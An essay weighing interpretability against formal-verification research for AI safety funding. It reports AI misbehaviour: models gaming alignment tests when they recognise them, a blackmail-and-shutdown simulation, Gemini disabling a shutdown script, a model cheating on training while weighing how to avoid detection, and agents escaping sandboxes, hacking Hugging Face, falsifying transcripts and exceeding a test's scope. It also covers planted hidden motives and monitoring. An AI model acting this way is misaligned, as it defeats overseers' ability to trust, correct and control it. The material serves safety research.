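A probe is a small classifier that detects one concept. To build a probe for "this is a test", researchers record a model's activations on some obvious tests and some ordinary requests, then fit a weighted sum that is positive for the tests and negative for the ordinary requests. The probe is about as simple as the single neuron that ran the thermostat. It detects only the concept it was built for, so researchers have to think of a concept before they can look for it. They can also use the same recordings to change what the model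 does. In an example with two numbers instead of the thousands in real activations, suppose the average is (3, 1) on tests and (1, 1) on ordinary requests. The difference, (2, 0), is a "steering vector". If researchers subtract it from the activations on a test, the later layers receive roughly what they would for an ordinary request.

Sparse autoencoders don't need a concept chosen in advance. They are meant to help with the problem that single neurons can be hard to interpret. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* describes a famous neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation, "superposition", is that a network with more concepts than neurons has to store several in each neuron. Researchers train the autoencoder to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a very long list, and label a feature by looking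 at the texts that activate it most. The rewriting loses information. Bushnaq estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) that replacing one layer's activations with a leading autoencoder's reconstruction usually made a language model's predictions about as bad as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power.

Circuit tracing follows how features influence each other from layer to layer. If a model is asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas and answers "Austin", a trace might show that a feature for Dallas activated one for Texas, which combined with one for capitals to produce the answer. Such links are hard to follow in the original network because each can run through an enormous number of neurons, so *Transcoders find interpretable LLM feature circuits* imitates a layer with a wider one in which few units are active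 at a time. Because the trace describes the imitation, researchers still have to check that the original works the same way.

The newest method translates activations into sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a language model together as a natural language autoencoder (NLA). One copy writes a description of an activation, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards closer matches, so the description has to carry information about the activation. When Claude Opus 4.6 was partway through completing a couplet, for instance, the description showed that the model already planned to end on "rabbit". A simpler tool, the Jacobian lens, reads out the concepts at a given layer without writing sentences about them. Ayonrinde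 and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that more reliably brings out the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

### Models that recognise a test

In 2025, Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it, and the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), the model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action in order to pass them. When a team led by Jack Lindsey subtracted a steering vector for test awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. The true rate may be higher, because steering only partly removed the awareness, but tampering with the activations may also have caused some of the misaligned behaviour.

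A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't always say so. In one of Anthropic's simulations, Claude learns that an engineer plans to shut it down, and also learns something compromising about the engineer. This tests whether Claude will blackmail the engineer. In some runs, Claude didn't resort to blackmail and wrote nothing about being tested, but the NLA's descriptions included "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

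Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives figures for other settings:

| Setting | Share with signs of test awareness in the NLA's descriptions |
|---|---|
| A test of whether Claude does something destructive while coding | 16% |
| SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark | 26% |
| Real conversations with users who had agreed to share them | Under 1% |

Claude never mentioned its suspicion in the coding test. The low figure for real conversations suggests that the NLA doesn't label conversations as tests indiscriminately. But the copy that writes the descriptions is a capable language model, and it might infer from an activation's content that the text looks like a test, whether or not the original model did.

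NLAs can also produce false descriptions. One description quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" from a text that did not contain it. Researchers can catch an error like this by reading the text, but they cannot check an invented motive this way. Anthropic therefore looks for themes that recur across many descriptions and tries to confirm them by other methods before relying on them.

Some findings lead to practical repairs. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, and NLAs helped researchers find the training data responsible. When Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, NLA descriptions showed that the model was considering how to avoid detection. Anthropic used NLAs in its audits of both models before release.

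### Hunting for a planted motive

Nobody knows how many motives an audit of a real model has missed. Researchers can measure how often audits miss a planted motive by running "auditing games", in which one group trains a model to have a hidden motive and auditors who don't know the motive try to discover it.

Anthropic played this game with a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe and asking for tips. One hidden motive explained them all, and the AI agents acting as auditors won if they identified it. Some interpretability tools had helped auditors win earlier games, but only by leading them to the training data that had created the motive. A real model's motive might come from very rare data, or from no particular data, so Anthropic also ran the game without giving the auditors access to the training data. Auditors then won 12%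 to 15% of the time with NLAs and less than 3% of the time without them, even when they had other interpretability tools.

This is a large improvement, but the auditors still failed in at least 85% of the games. Anthropic calls the game a toy model of misalignment and interprets the results cautiously. A motive that researchers plant may be easier or harder to find than one that develops during ordinary training, and nobody has a confirmed example of the second kind for comparison.

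### When the simple method wins

More elaborate tools haven't always worked better. Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. Contrary to the team's prediction, classifiers built from an autoencoder's readable features mostly did not handle unfamiliar data better than ordinary probes. Autoencoders also did poorly at making models forget chosen information, and they were no better than plain steering at suppressing Sonnet 4.5's test awareness.

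Nanda and colleagues still think autoencoders are good at finding things nobody was looking for. Researchers have used them to extract a hidden goal and discover that models represent whether they can recall any facts about a person or thing. But when researchers already know what they want to study, Nanda and colleagues recommend collecting examples of it and using a simpler method.

Researchers can sometimes explain a model's behavior without looking inside it. DeepMind's team studied why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes resisted being shut down. The model was solving mathematics problems on a system that would shut down before it had finished. It could prevent this by disabling a script, and it sometimes did so even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes down before it answers, and found that the resistance came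 from conflicting instructions in a badly written prompt, not from a drive for self-preservation. Once they told the model that the shutdown took priority, it always complied.

### Two teams change course

DeepMind's team drew a general lesson from these results, announcing in December 2025 that it had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks in favour of "pragmatic" interpretability. Each project must now address a problem that matters for safety and have a "proxy task", a measurable test of progress on today's models. The auditing game is one such task. Researchers start with the simplest methods, such as prompting and probes, and develop new ones only if those fail. Nanda, who leads the team, and his colleagues were disappointed by the progress of more ambitious work, including their own, and found that most existing techniques struggled with large models that act as agents and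 reason at length. After interviewing Nanda, the podcaster Robert Wiblin wrote that the field's most ambitious vision was "probably dead".

Some readers objected, and one argued that the most important breakthroughs come from curiosity, and that Newton or Darwin could not have planned theirs by asking what would be useful within ten years. Nanda and colleagues concede that this might be true and want some of the field to keep doing basic science, but they think too many researchers already prefer it.

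Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, thinks the ambitious goal is closer than it looks. Almost none of the last-layer neurons were easy to interpret in InceptionV1, an early image model that helped convince the field that networks were tangled. Ordinary design improvements, with no change in size or training data, raised the interpretable share to between 99% and 100%. Cammarata also reports that most neurons are now understandable in models with up to trillions of parameters, and calls the essay a working hypothesis. Even if the hypothesis is right, understanding most neurons individually would not yet explain how billions of connections between them produce a decision.

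Anthropic's interpretability team long pursued the kind of complete explanation that DeepMind's team gave up on. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced on 3 December 2026 that the Anthropic team's priorities had also shifted, towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while translating activations into text was proving tractable. Anthropic is now basing production monitors on text-based tools, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

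These decisions also matter for program-based research. Compact proofs and program extraction both depend on a detailed account of how a network works, and two of the teams best placed to supply one now work mostly on other things.

### Monitoring and investigations

Anthropic changed course partly because models are writing down less of their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without showing its steps, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey expects monitors that read only text to miss more as this continues. The UK's AI Security Institute also warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade, and its *Technical primer* (2026) describes the limits of many techniques as "poorly understood".

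An incident in July 2026 showed the limits of investigating AI agents from text alone. Agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their sandboxes and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They worked from about 1,300 transcripts and could not question the main model involved. The agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated. In *Unread, Not Unreadable*, the blogger James Henry (2026) searched METR's 91-page report and found no mention of activations or interpretability.

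Better interpretability might have helped explain why the agents carried out the break-in, but a simpler tool could have limited the damage. OpenAI said its chain-of-thought monitor, had it been running, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

The compute that interpretability needs also limits where developers can use it. After Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems in four incidents, Anthropic looked for more. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude read the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. An NLA writes hundreds of tokens about every activation. If each flagged transcript had 10,000 tokens, and an NLA wrote 300 tokens about the activation at each one, it would have to write about 28 trillion tokens.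 In May, Anthropic considered NLAs impractical for large-scale monitoring during training.

Interpretability is better suited to explaining a few incidents people have already found. In August 2026, AISI reported that Mythos 5 had taken actions beyond the scope of a cybersecurity test in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines what those runs reveal about the model's alignment. Lindsey's team has put considerable effort into such investigations, which often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

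### How much weight do outside evaluators give it?

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives four grounds for thinking that its models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed: experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce misalignment, the way Anthropic trained these models, and its alignment assessment. Interpretability belongs mainly to the assessment, where Anthropic used NLAs on Opus 4.6. One limitation the report lists is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

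METR reviewed this argument in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was probably low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The review was relatively lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but made no redactions.

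The argument that a model is safe because its capabilities are limited gets weaker with every new model, so safety assessments will have to rely more on other evidence. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Models may do well on alignment benchmarks because training taught them to game the benchmarks. Interpretability could help detect this, as it did with Sonnet 4.5, but evaluators don't yet have a standard for how good the evidence must be.

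### Why a clean result proves little

No existing method can show that a model has no bad motive. Nanda is optimistic about using interpretability to demonstrate misalignment, but adds that "failure to do so tells us little" (quoted in Henry, *Whatever the Odds*, 2026).

Some arithmetic shows why. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden motive, and an audit finds such a motive 15% of the time, as in the best result with NLAs, and never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds something, the question is settled. If it finds nothing, the chance of a hidden motive falls only from 10% to

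(0.10 × 0.85) / (0.10 × 0.85 + 0.90) ≈ 8.6%

An audit that found 90% of hidden motives would reduce the chance to 1.1%. But researchers can measure the detection rate only on motives they planted, and a capable model's own motive might be harder to find. Developers could also spoil the evidence by accident if they kept retraining a model until the warning signs disappeared, because the motive might remain.

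The usual reply is that weak evidence is still useful in combination. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) acknowledges that reading a model's written reasoning, like every other known oversight method, lets some misbehaviour through, and recommends using it alongside the others. Suppose three methods each miss half of all hidden motives. If they fail independently, all three miss a motive 12.5% of the time, and three clean results reduce the 10% chance of a hidden motive to about 1.4%. If they all miss the same motives, the second and third add nothing and the chance is still 5.3%.

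Nanda and colleagues list independence from other methods as a strength of interpretability, because a model that has learned to write innocent-looking reasoning may still have revealing activations. Verified software and runtime monitors are even more independent, since they limit what a model can do regardless of its motive. But these safeguards aren't fully independent of one another, because a more capable model may be better both at concealing a motive and at finding gaps in a specification.

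Nanda doesn't expect interpretability, or any other current line of research, to provide highly reliable safeguards against superintelligence, but thinks interpretability is useful enough for earlier systems to justify the investment. The table compares what interpretability and program-based tools can do about particular failures.

| Failure | Interpretability | Program-based tools |
|---|---|---|
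| A model behaves well only because it recognises a test | Can catch it, as with Sonnet 4.5 | Can't detect it |
| Faulty training data causes strange behaviour | Can help to find the data | Can block some of the behaviour but can't explain it |
| A model has a hidden motive | Catches some cases, but can't show that there is no such motive | Can't detect it, but can limit the harm |
| A model gives a wrong answer in good faith | May show that the model lacks the relevant knowledge | A proof checker can reject the answer if there is a specification |
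| An agent tries to break a stated rule | May explain why | A runtime monitor can block the action |
| A model's advice is harmful but breaks no rule | May reveal the motive, if there is one | Can't catch it |
| The software around a model has an exploitable flaw | Can't catch it | A proof can rule out whole classes of flaws |

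## How should money and people be divided between the two?

Interpretability and program-based tools catch different failures, so a funder might want both. But money is limited, and few people are expert in both fields. The best division depends on what each field would produce if end-to-end neural networks win, and on how much of that others already fund.

### A break-even calculation

Let *p* be the chance that program-based AI wins. Suppose £10 million of program-based research yields 20 units of benefit if it wins, because people would then have AI systems they could read and verify. If it loses, it yields *R* units, its residual value. The same £10 million spent on interpretability yields 3 units if neural networks win and nothing otherwise. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured any of them. The expected benefits are

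- program-based research: 20*p* + *R*(1 − *p*)
- interpretability: 3(1 − *p*)

and they are equal when

*R* = 3 − 20*p* / (1 − *p*)

| Chance that program-based AI wins | Break-even residual value | Share of the program-based bet's expected benefit that is residual |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.80 | 93% |
| 5% | 1.95 | 65% |
| 10% | 0.78 | 26% |

If program-based AI has more than about a 13% chance of winning, program-based research is the better bet even if it would be worthless when neural networks win. At 1%, the comparison depends almost entirely on the research's residual value, which is what it would be worth if neural networks win. Doubling the value of a program-based win from 20 units to 40 would lower the break-even residual value only from 2.80 to 2.60. At 5%, the same change would lower it from 1.95 to 0.89, so people who think 5% is about right still have reason to debate how valuable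 a program-based win would be.

The assumption that interpretability is worthless if programs win matters much less. If interpretability were worth 2 units in that case, the break-even point at 5% would rise only to 2.05.

*R* is an average over two ways neural networks could win. They might still write programs that people can check, in which case program-based research is worth, say, 3 units, or they might act directly, in which case it is worth 1. If networks write checkable programs in 80% of their victories, *R* is 2.6, and program-based research is the better bet at *p* = 5% but not at 1%. If they do so in only 40%, *R* is 1.8, and interpretability is the better bet at both values of *p*.

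### What experts thought in early 2025

Few real estimates exist to replace these numbers. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) drew on a conference of more than 100 people from 11 countries, but it lists research areas without ranking them. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) sought a ranking by inviting 515 researchers to score 105 areas of AI safety and security research. Of those invited, 53 responded, each rating only the areas they knew.

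Respondents used a scale from 1 to 5 to say how far they agreed with two statements about each area:

- *Importance*: solving its main problems would significantly reduce the risk that AI kills more than 100 people or does more than $10 billion of damage.
- *Tractability*: another $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

An area's "promise" is its average importance rating multiplied by its average tractability rating, so the maximum is 25. The table shows the areas closest to the two bets, with the number of raters in brackets.

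| Area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.7 |
| Validating and applying interpretability methods | 4.38 (8) | 4.00 (7) | 17.5 |
| Verifiable and robust AI architectures | 3.92 (12) | 3.33 (12) | 13.06 |
| Formal verification of AI systems | 3.82 (11) | 3.09 (11) | 11.8 |
| Interpretability foundations | 3.38 (8) | 3.43 (7) | 11.57 |
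| Feature and circuit analysis | 3.43 (7) | 3.17 (6) | 10.86 |

Applied interpretability scores well above both program-based areas, but circuit analysis, which is also interpretability research, scores below them. A funder who followed these scores would therefore choose between projects rather than between fields. Monitoring AI agents, which can use formal rules, neural networks or both, has the highest score in the table.

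Experts disagreed about verifiable architectures more than about any other area. The variance of their scores, averaged over the two questions, was 2.80, compared with about 4 if half had given the lowest score and half the highest. Many of them must therefore have held nearly opposite views. Circuit analysis came second, at 2.56, while applied interpretability had a variance of only 0.44.

Applied interpretability scored 0.46 points higher than verifiable architectures on importance and 0.67 higher on tractability, but the samples are tiny and the standard error of each difference is about 0.54, so chance could easily explain either gap. The two areas also had different raters. If researchers tend to favour their own subject, the scores partly reflect who answered. O'Brien and colleagues could not check this because the survey was anonymous.

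The responses also date from December 2024 to March 2025, before AI-written proofs became cheap. The survey describes verifiable architectures, for which its taxonomy cites the guaranteed safe AI paper, as AI systems designed so that people can prove things about them. It describes formal verification as applying to AI models and algorithms. Neither description covers proving ordinary software secure, where formal methods have since made the most progress. The scores are therefore better evidence about the original bet than about the value that remains if end-to-end neural networks win.

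### What companies would pay for anyway

A funder should count only results that would not have happened, or not in time, without its money. The share of results that meets this test is called additionality. If 70% of the residual value would arrive anyway, only 30% counts. The gross *R* would then have to be about 6.5 for the bets to break even at *p* = 5%, and about 9.3 at *p* = 1%.

Investors have put a lot of money into companies building AI that proves its results since the survey. In March 2026 the start-up Axiom raised $200 million, according to SiliconANGLE's *Verifiable AI startup Axiom raises $200M to prove AI-generated code is safe* (2026). Its rival Harmonic raised $120 million, according to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026). According to SiliconANGLE's *Pramaana Labs raises $27M to make AI prove its answers* (2026), Pramaana Labs raised $27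 million for a product that returns an answer only if it can prove the answer correct under the rules of a field. The company is starting with tax, medical diagnosis, cybersecurity and financial compliance.

Two more companies raised money in the autumn. *&Truth Raises $70 Million to Automate Formal Software Verification* (Kim, 2026) describes a company that is building on Lean and plans to make its basic libraries open source. *Anthropic's Series A lead investor, Jaan Tallinn, backs Sequent* (Dina, 2026) reports a $2.2 million round for a tool that searches for proofs that software obeys its safety rules. The five rounds total about $419 million, several times the budget of ARIA's whole programme.

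AI developers and cloud companies also pay for this work themselves. The proofs about 123 open-source libraries came from Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, as Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, notes, and Google DeepMind paid for the proofs about Signal. Amazon employs Lean's creator, Leo de Moura, as a vice president, according to Lorica (2026), in *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*

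This doesn't prove that 70% is the right discount. Axiom and Harmonic also work on pure mathematics, which may do little for safety. Some of the investors may care about safety as much as profit. Tallinn is a long-standing funder of AI safety research, and &Truth said its money came from leaders in AI safety as well as venture capital. If such people invested for the sake of safety, part of the $419 million is safety funding, the kind of money whose effect a funder is trying to estimate.

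The same discount applies to interpretability, because companies want it too. Goodfire, where Cammarata works, raised $150 million in February 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 billion. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* reports that the company halved a language model's rate of made-up statements and found a new class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's disease inside a biological model. Its partners include Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic.

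After AI agents caused security breaches at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, the company's leaders spoke to Goodfire several times. OpenAI explored buying it for more than $5 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI 'Thinks'*. In November, OpenAI invited Goodfire and three non-profits (METR, Apollo Research and Transluce) to assess its models and safeguards from inside the company, according to its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have their own interpretability teams.

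If half of interpretability's 3 units would arrive anyway, the gross *R* needed to break even at *p* = 5% falls from 6.5 to about 1.5. If the same share of every benefit in the model would arrive anyway, the discounts cancel and the break-even point returns to 1.95. A funder therefore needs to know which field would lose more if the money went elsewhere, which can't be inferred from the size of the commercial market. Companies may sell proofs about tax returns without ever examining the specification of a system meant to contain a misaligned model, or look for biomarkers without ever looking for hidden motives.

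### Work that companies leave undone

Auditing specifications is probably neglected work. Customers pay for a proof, but few can tell whether it proves the right thing, and the seller has no strong reason to find out. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, an essay for people who fund cyber defence, cites a 2024 study that found ten specification bugs in real libraries, including an encryption library from AWS.

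Such audits might be cheap. The proofs about Signal depend on specifications and a processor model that total about 26,000 lines. An expert who could check 50 lines an hour would need 520 hours, or 13 weeks. At a salary of £100,000 a year, the audit would cost about £25,000, so £500,000 would pay for 20 of them. The reading speed and salary are guesses, but even at ten times the cost, an audit would be much cheaper than the proofs investors are funding.

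The essay also describes a free-rider problem. Everyone who uses a popular open-source library benefits if somebody verifies it, but its maintainers bear most of the cost, and no single company has a strong reason to pay. AI makes the proof cheaper, but most of the remaining cost still falls on the maintainers.

Verified code can also go unused. Researchers spent ten years on miTLS, a verified implementation of the protocol that secures most web traffic, but far more people use OpenSSL, which is not formally verified. One reason is that programs written for OpenSSL would have to be rewritten to use miTLS. A funder could pay for that rewriting, or make a grant conditional on a plan for adoption.

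Companies may neglect some work on neural networks too. O'Brien and colleagues point out that developers can have an incentive to understate what their models can do, for example to meet a regulatory standard. Developers may therefore invest too little in methods for detecting abilities that a model hides during tests. They may also neglect independent measurements of how often interpretability audits miss a planted motive, because a company that relies on its audits gains little from publishing a poor result.

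Several public and charitable funders invited proposals in 2025 and 2026:

- Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, planned to spend $40 million on 21 research areas in 2025. They included experiments on whether models can hide dangerous behaviour.
- The Alignment Project, run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers alignment, interpretability and control, which means keeping a model safe even if it resists oversight. It started with £15 million, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. By February 2026 it had £27 million, £5.6 million of it from OpenAI, and had awarded its first grants to 60 projects, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.
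- Schmidt Sciences, another charitable funder, offered either up to $1 million or $1 million to $5 million and more for projects of one to three years, according to *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)*. One of its aims is to explain why models still learn the wrong goals despite safety training, as Oregon State University's *2026 Science of Trustworthy AI Grant* describes.
- ARIA is funding 15 small projects of up to £500,000 each, outside its main programme. ARIA's *Mathematics for Safe AI* lists a large benchmark for software verification and a project on verifying AI safety at the level of hardware.
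- The American agencies DARPA and NSF asked researchers for ideas for AI Forge, a possible programme with projects of $750,000 to $3 million on interpretability, control and robustness, according to the grant-listing site Granted AI. A request for ideas doesn't commit them to spending anything.

Most of these calls focus on the behaviour and inner workings of neural networks. ARIA is the main exception. It offers small grants and is spending £22 million on verified cyber defences. The Foresight Institute's *Request for Proposals* also lists formal verification, but the institute is changing the scheme's focus and planned to fund only a few exceptional projects in its next round. Public money for program-based research therefore depends heavily on one agency, whose programme ends in 2027.

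Funding for work on neural networks isn't secure either. According to AISI's *The Alignment Project*, applications have closed and the institute is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants.

ARIA expects that AI will soon produce more than people can check in science, engineering and decision-making, as it already does in software. The start-ups may leave a growing gap in these areas, because they mostly sell proofs about code, mathematics and written rules. Languages for describing a power grid or a supply chain have fewer obvious buyers.

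### Why the weaker bet still gets a share

The break-even model compares two ways to spend one fixed sum. If each extra pound were as useful as the last, a funder should give everything to the better option, however small its advantage. In practice, the best projects in a field usually get funded first, so later money goes to less promising ones.

Suppose £*x* million yields 2√*x* units of benefit in program-based research and 3√*x* in interpretability. Quadrupling the money in either field then doubles its benefit. The coefficients 2 and 3 correspond roughly to *p* = 5% and *R* = 1 in the earlier model. The table shows the benefit a funder with £13 million gets from different splits.

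| Program-based research | Interpretability | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|
| £0 | £13 million | 10.8 |
| £4 million | £9 million | 13.0 |
| £6.5 million | £6.5 million | 12.7 |
| £13 million | £0 | 7.2 |

The best split gives the weaker bet 4/13 of the money, or about 31%. At that point, the next £1 million would yield about half a unit in either field, so moving money between them gains nothing. In general, the shares are proportional to the squares of the strengths, which are 4 and 9 here.

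An even split is only 2% worse than the best split, while giving everything to interpretability is 17% worse. A funder who can't tell which kind of research is more promising therefore loses little by funding both about equally.

The exact share depends on how quickly returns diminish. If benefits grew with the 0.8th power of spending instead of the square root, the weaker bet would get about 12%. Some evidence supports square-root returns in verification. According to *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, limited data suggest that proof effort grows with the square of a program's size, so a team with four times the money could verify a program only twice as large. But the data are from before AI wrote most proofs, and a funder can avoid these diminishing returns by verifying several small programs instead of one big one.

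Other people's spending counts towards the split. Suppose companies have already put £6 million into program-based research and nothing into interpretability, and a funder has £7 million to add. The best division of the combined £13 million is still £4 million for program-based research and £9 million for interpretability. Program-based research already has more than its share, so the funder should give all £7 million to interpretability. If companies had put their £6 million into interpretability instead, the funder should give £4 million, or 57% of the new money, to program-based research, even though it is the weaker bet.

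How a field is defined therefore matters. The companies' £6 million might all have gone into searching for proofs and none into auditing specifications. Audits would then be at the start of their own curve of diminishing returns, where money does the most good, and a funder who looked only at the total for program-based research would miss this opportunity.

### Do both bets fail in the same worlds?

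If two projects prevent different harms, their benefits add up, and the expected total doesn't depend on whether they tend to fail together. A proof that protects a water company from hackers is worth the same whether or not interpretability works. But if both projects are meant to prevent the same disaster, the second is valuable only when the first fails.

Suppose each of the two approaches has a 30% chance of stopping a misaligned model from escaping. If the chances are independent, at least one approach works 51% of the time. That figure falls to 30% if they always work in the same cases, which would mean the money spent on one of them was wasted, and rises to 60% if they never do.

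There are reasons to put some money and people into each. Interpretability can still help when a network acts directly and leaves little for checkers to inspect, and a verified kernel can still confine a model whose hidden motive no audit detects.

The two fields are more likely to fail together if AI progress is very fast, because neither would have time to finish and a much more capable model might defeat the methods of both. Better probes and proofs also won't help if companies don't use them. OpenAI, for example, wasn't running its monitor before the break-in at Hugging Face. A funder worried about these cases would get more from a third kind of project, such as persuading companies to use the safeguards they already have, than from adjusting the split between the two fields.

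The two kinds of research can also make each other more useful. Interpretability tools need reliable records of what a model computed, and verified software could make those records harder to falsify than the transcripts from the Hugging Face break-in were.

### What to fund first

What a grant adds depends on how much sooner it gets the work done. Suppose a verified library would prevent £5 million of damage a year, and companies would build it by 2029 without help. A grant that brings it forward to 2027 would prevent an extra £10 million of damage, but one that finishes it in 2029 would add nothing.

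ARIA cancelled its machine-learning grant because it expected the capabilities to arrive by default. Other funders could easily have paid for progress that was coming anyway. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* considered it most plausible that AI would speed up verification 3 to 10 times over the next few years. It estimated that even with a tenfold speedup, 40 people would need five years to verify a program of 100,000 lines. It listed the compression library zlib as a candidate for verification, and doubted how much AI would help with programs that do several things at once. A funder who had hired 40 people for five years would have overpaid, because Claude has since verified the Linux kernel's version of zlib, and AI agents have verified a small kernel that runs on several processor cores.

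It makes sense to postpone work that general AI progress will soon make easy, such as searching for proofs, and to start early on work that takes years however good the models are. One example is training people to judge specifications. Another is getting cautious organisations to replace old software, since operators of critical infrastructure can be slow to install even urgent security fixes.

Waiting is also a disadvantage when a benefit is needed soon. Dalrymple told ARIA that the programme turned to software partly because AI might change society sooner than expected, and information technology gives feedback much faster than other fields. A verified firewall could protect a power grid's internet connections long before anyone had a formal model of the whole grid.

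The need for interpretability methods that read activations may grow quickly, because models are writing down less of their reasoning. But better models may do much of this research, just as they now write proofs. The case for paying people today is strongest for experiments that help with models already in use, and for tests that will show whether future AI-written explanations are true.

### A large funder and one researcher

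A funder with £50 million can run into diminishing returns in either field, so it has good reason to split the money. It can also pay for work that small grants can't complete. O'Brien and colleagues recommend spending less than $10 million over two years on work such as independent tests of dangerous capabilities and tools for overseeing AI. For security work, such as protecting the supply chain of AI software, they recommend larger programmes over two to five years. Access control, one of the security areas, scored 4.75 for importance but only 2.75 for what $10 million could achieve, though only four respondents rated it. Verified software could contribute to this security work, and long-term funding would help it more than another small grant.

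£500,000 is too little to change the returns in either field, so a funder with that much might as well support the single best project it can find. That could be a cheap experiment on verifiable architectures, which experts disagree about. If half of them think an approach is very promising and half think it is close to useless, an experiment that could change either side's mind may be worth more than its direct results.

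More funding doesn't immediately produce more researchers. O'Brien and colleagues describe a shortage of researchers with the right skills, and five respondents named a lack of funding for top talent as the main obstacle to progress in testing for dangerous capabilities. Anyone hiring verification experts now also competes with start-ups that have just raised hundreds of millions of dollars. If a new grant only moves an expert from one safety project to another, or raises salaries, it adds little work that wouldn't have happened anyway. Funding for training adds people to the field, but they take years to become useful.

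An individual researcher shouldn't divide their time the way a funder divides money. Someone who spent 31% of their time on proofs and 69% on studying activations would probably be mediocre at both. Personal fit can also outweigh the difference in value between the fields. Suppose an hour of average work is worth 2 units in program-based research and 3 in interpretability. A person who is twice as productive as average at proofs and only average at interpretability should work on proofs, because they would produce 4 units an hour instead of 3.

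Choosing one field doesn't rule out the other later. Jason Gross, who led the work on compact proofs about neural networks, now has one of ARIA's small grants for SFBench, a project with Redwood Research and Theorem. Theorem also worked with Anthropic on the proofs about open-source libraries. Writing precise definitions and looking for cases where a claim fails are useful skills in both fields. Knowledge of Lean's libraries or of how to train a sparse autoencoder transfers less well, and AI may soon supply much of it. A student who is unsure which field will prove more useful could start with the skills that both need, and specialise once it is clearer what AI will do by itself.
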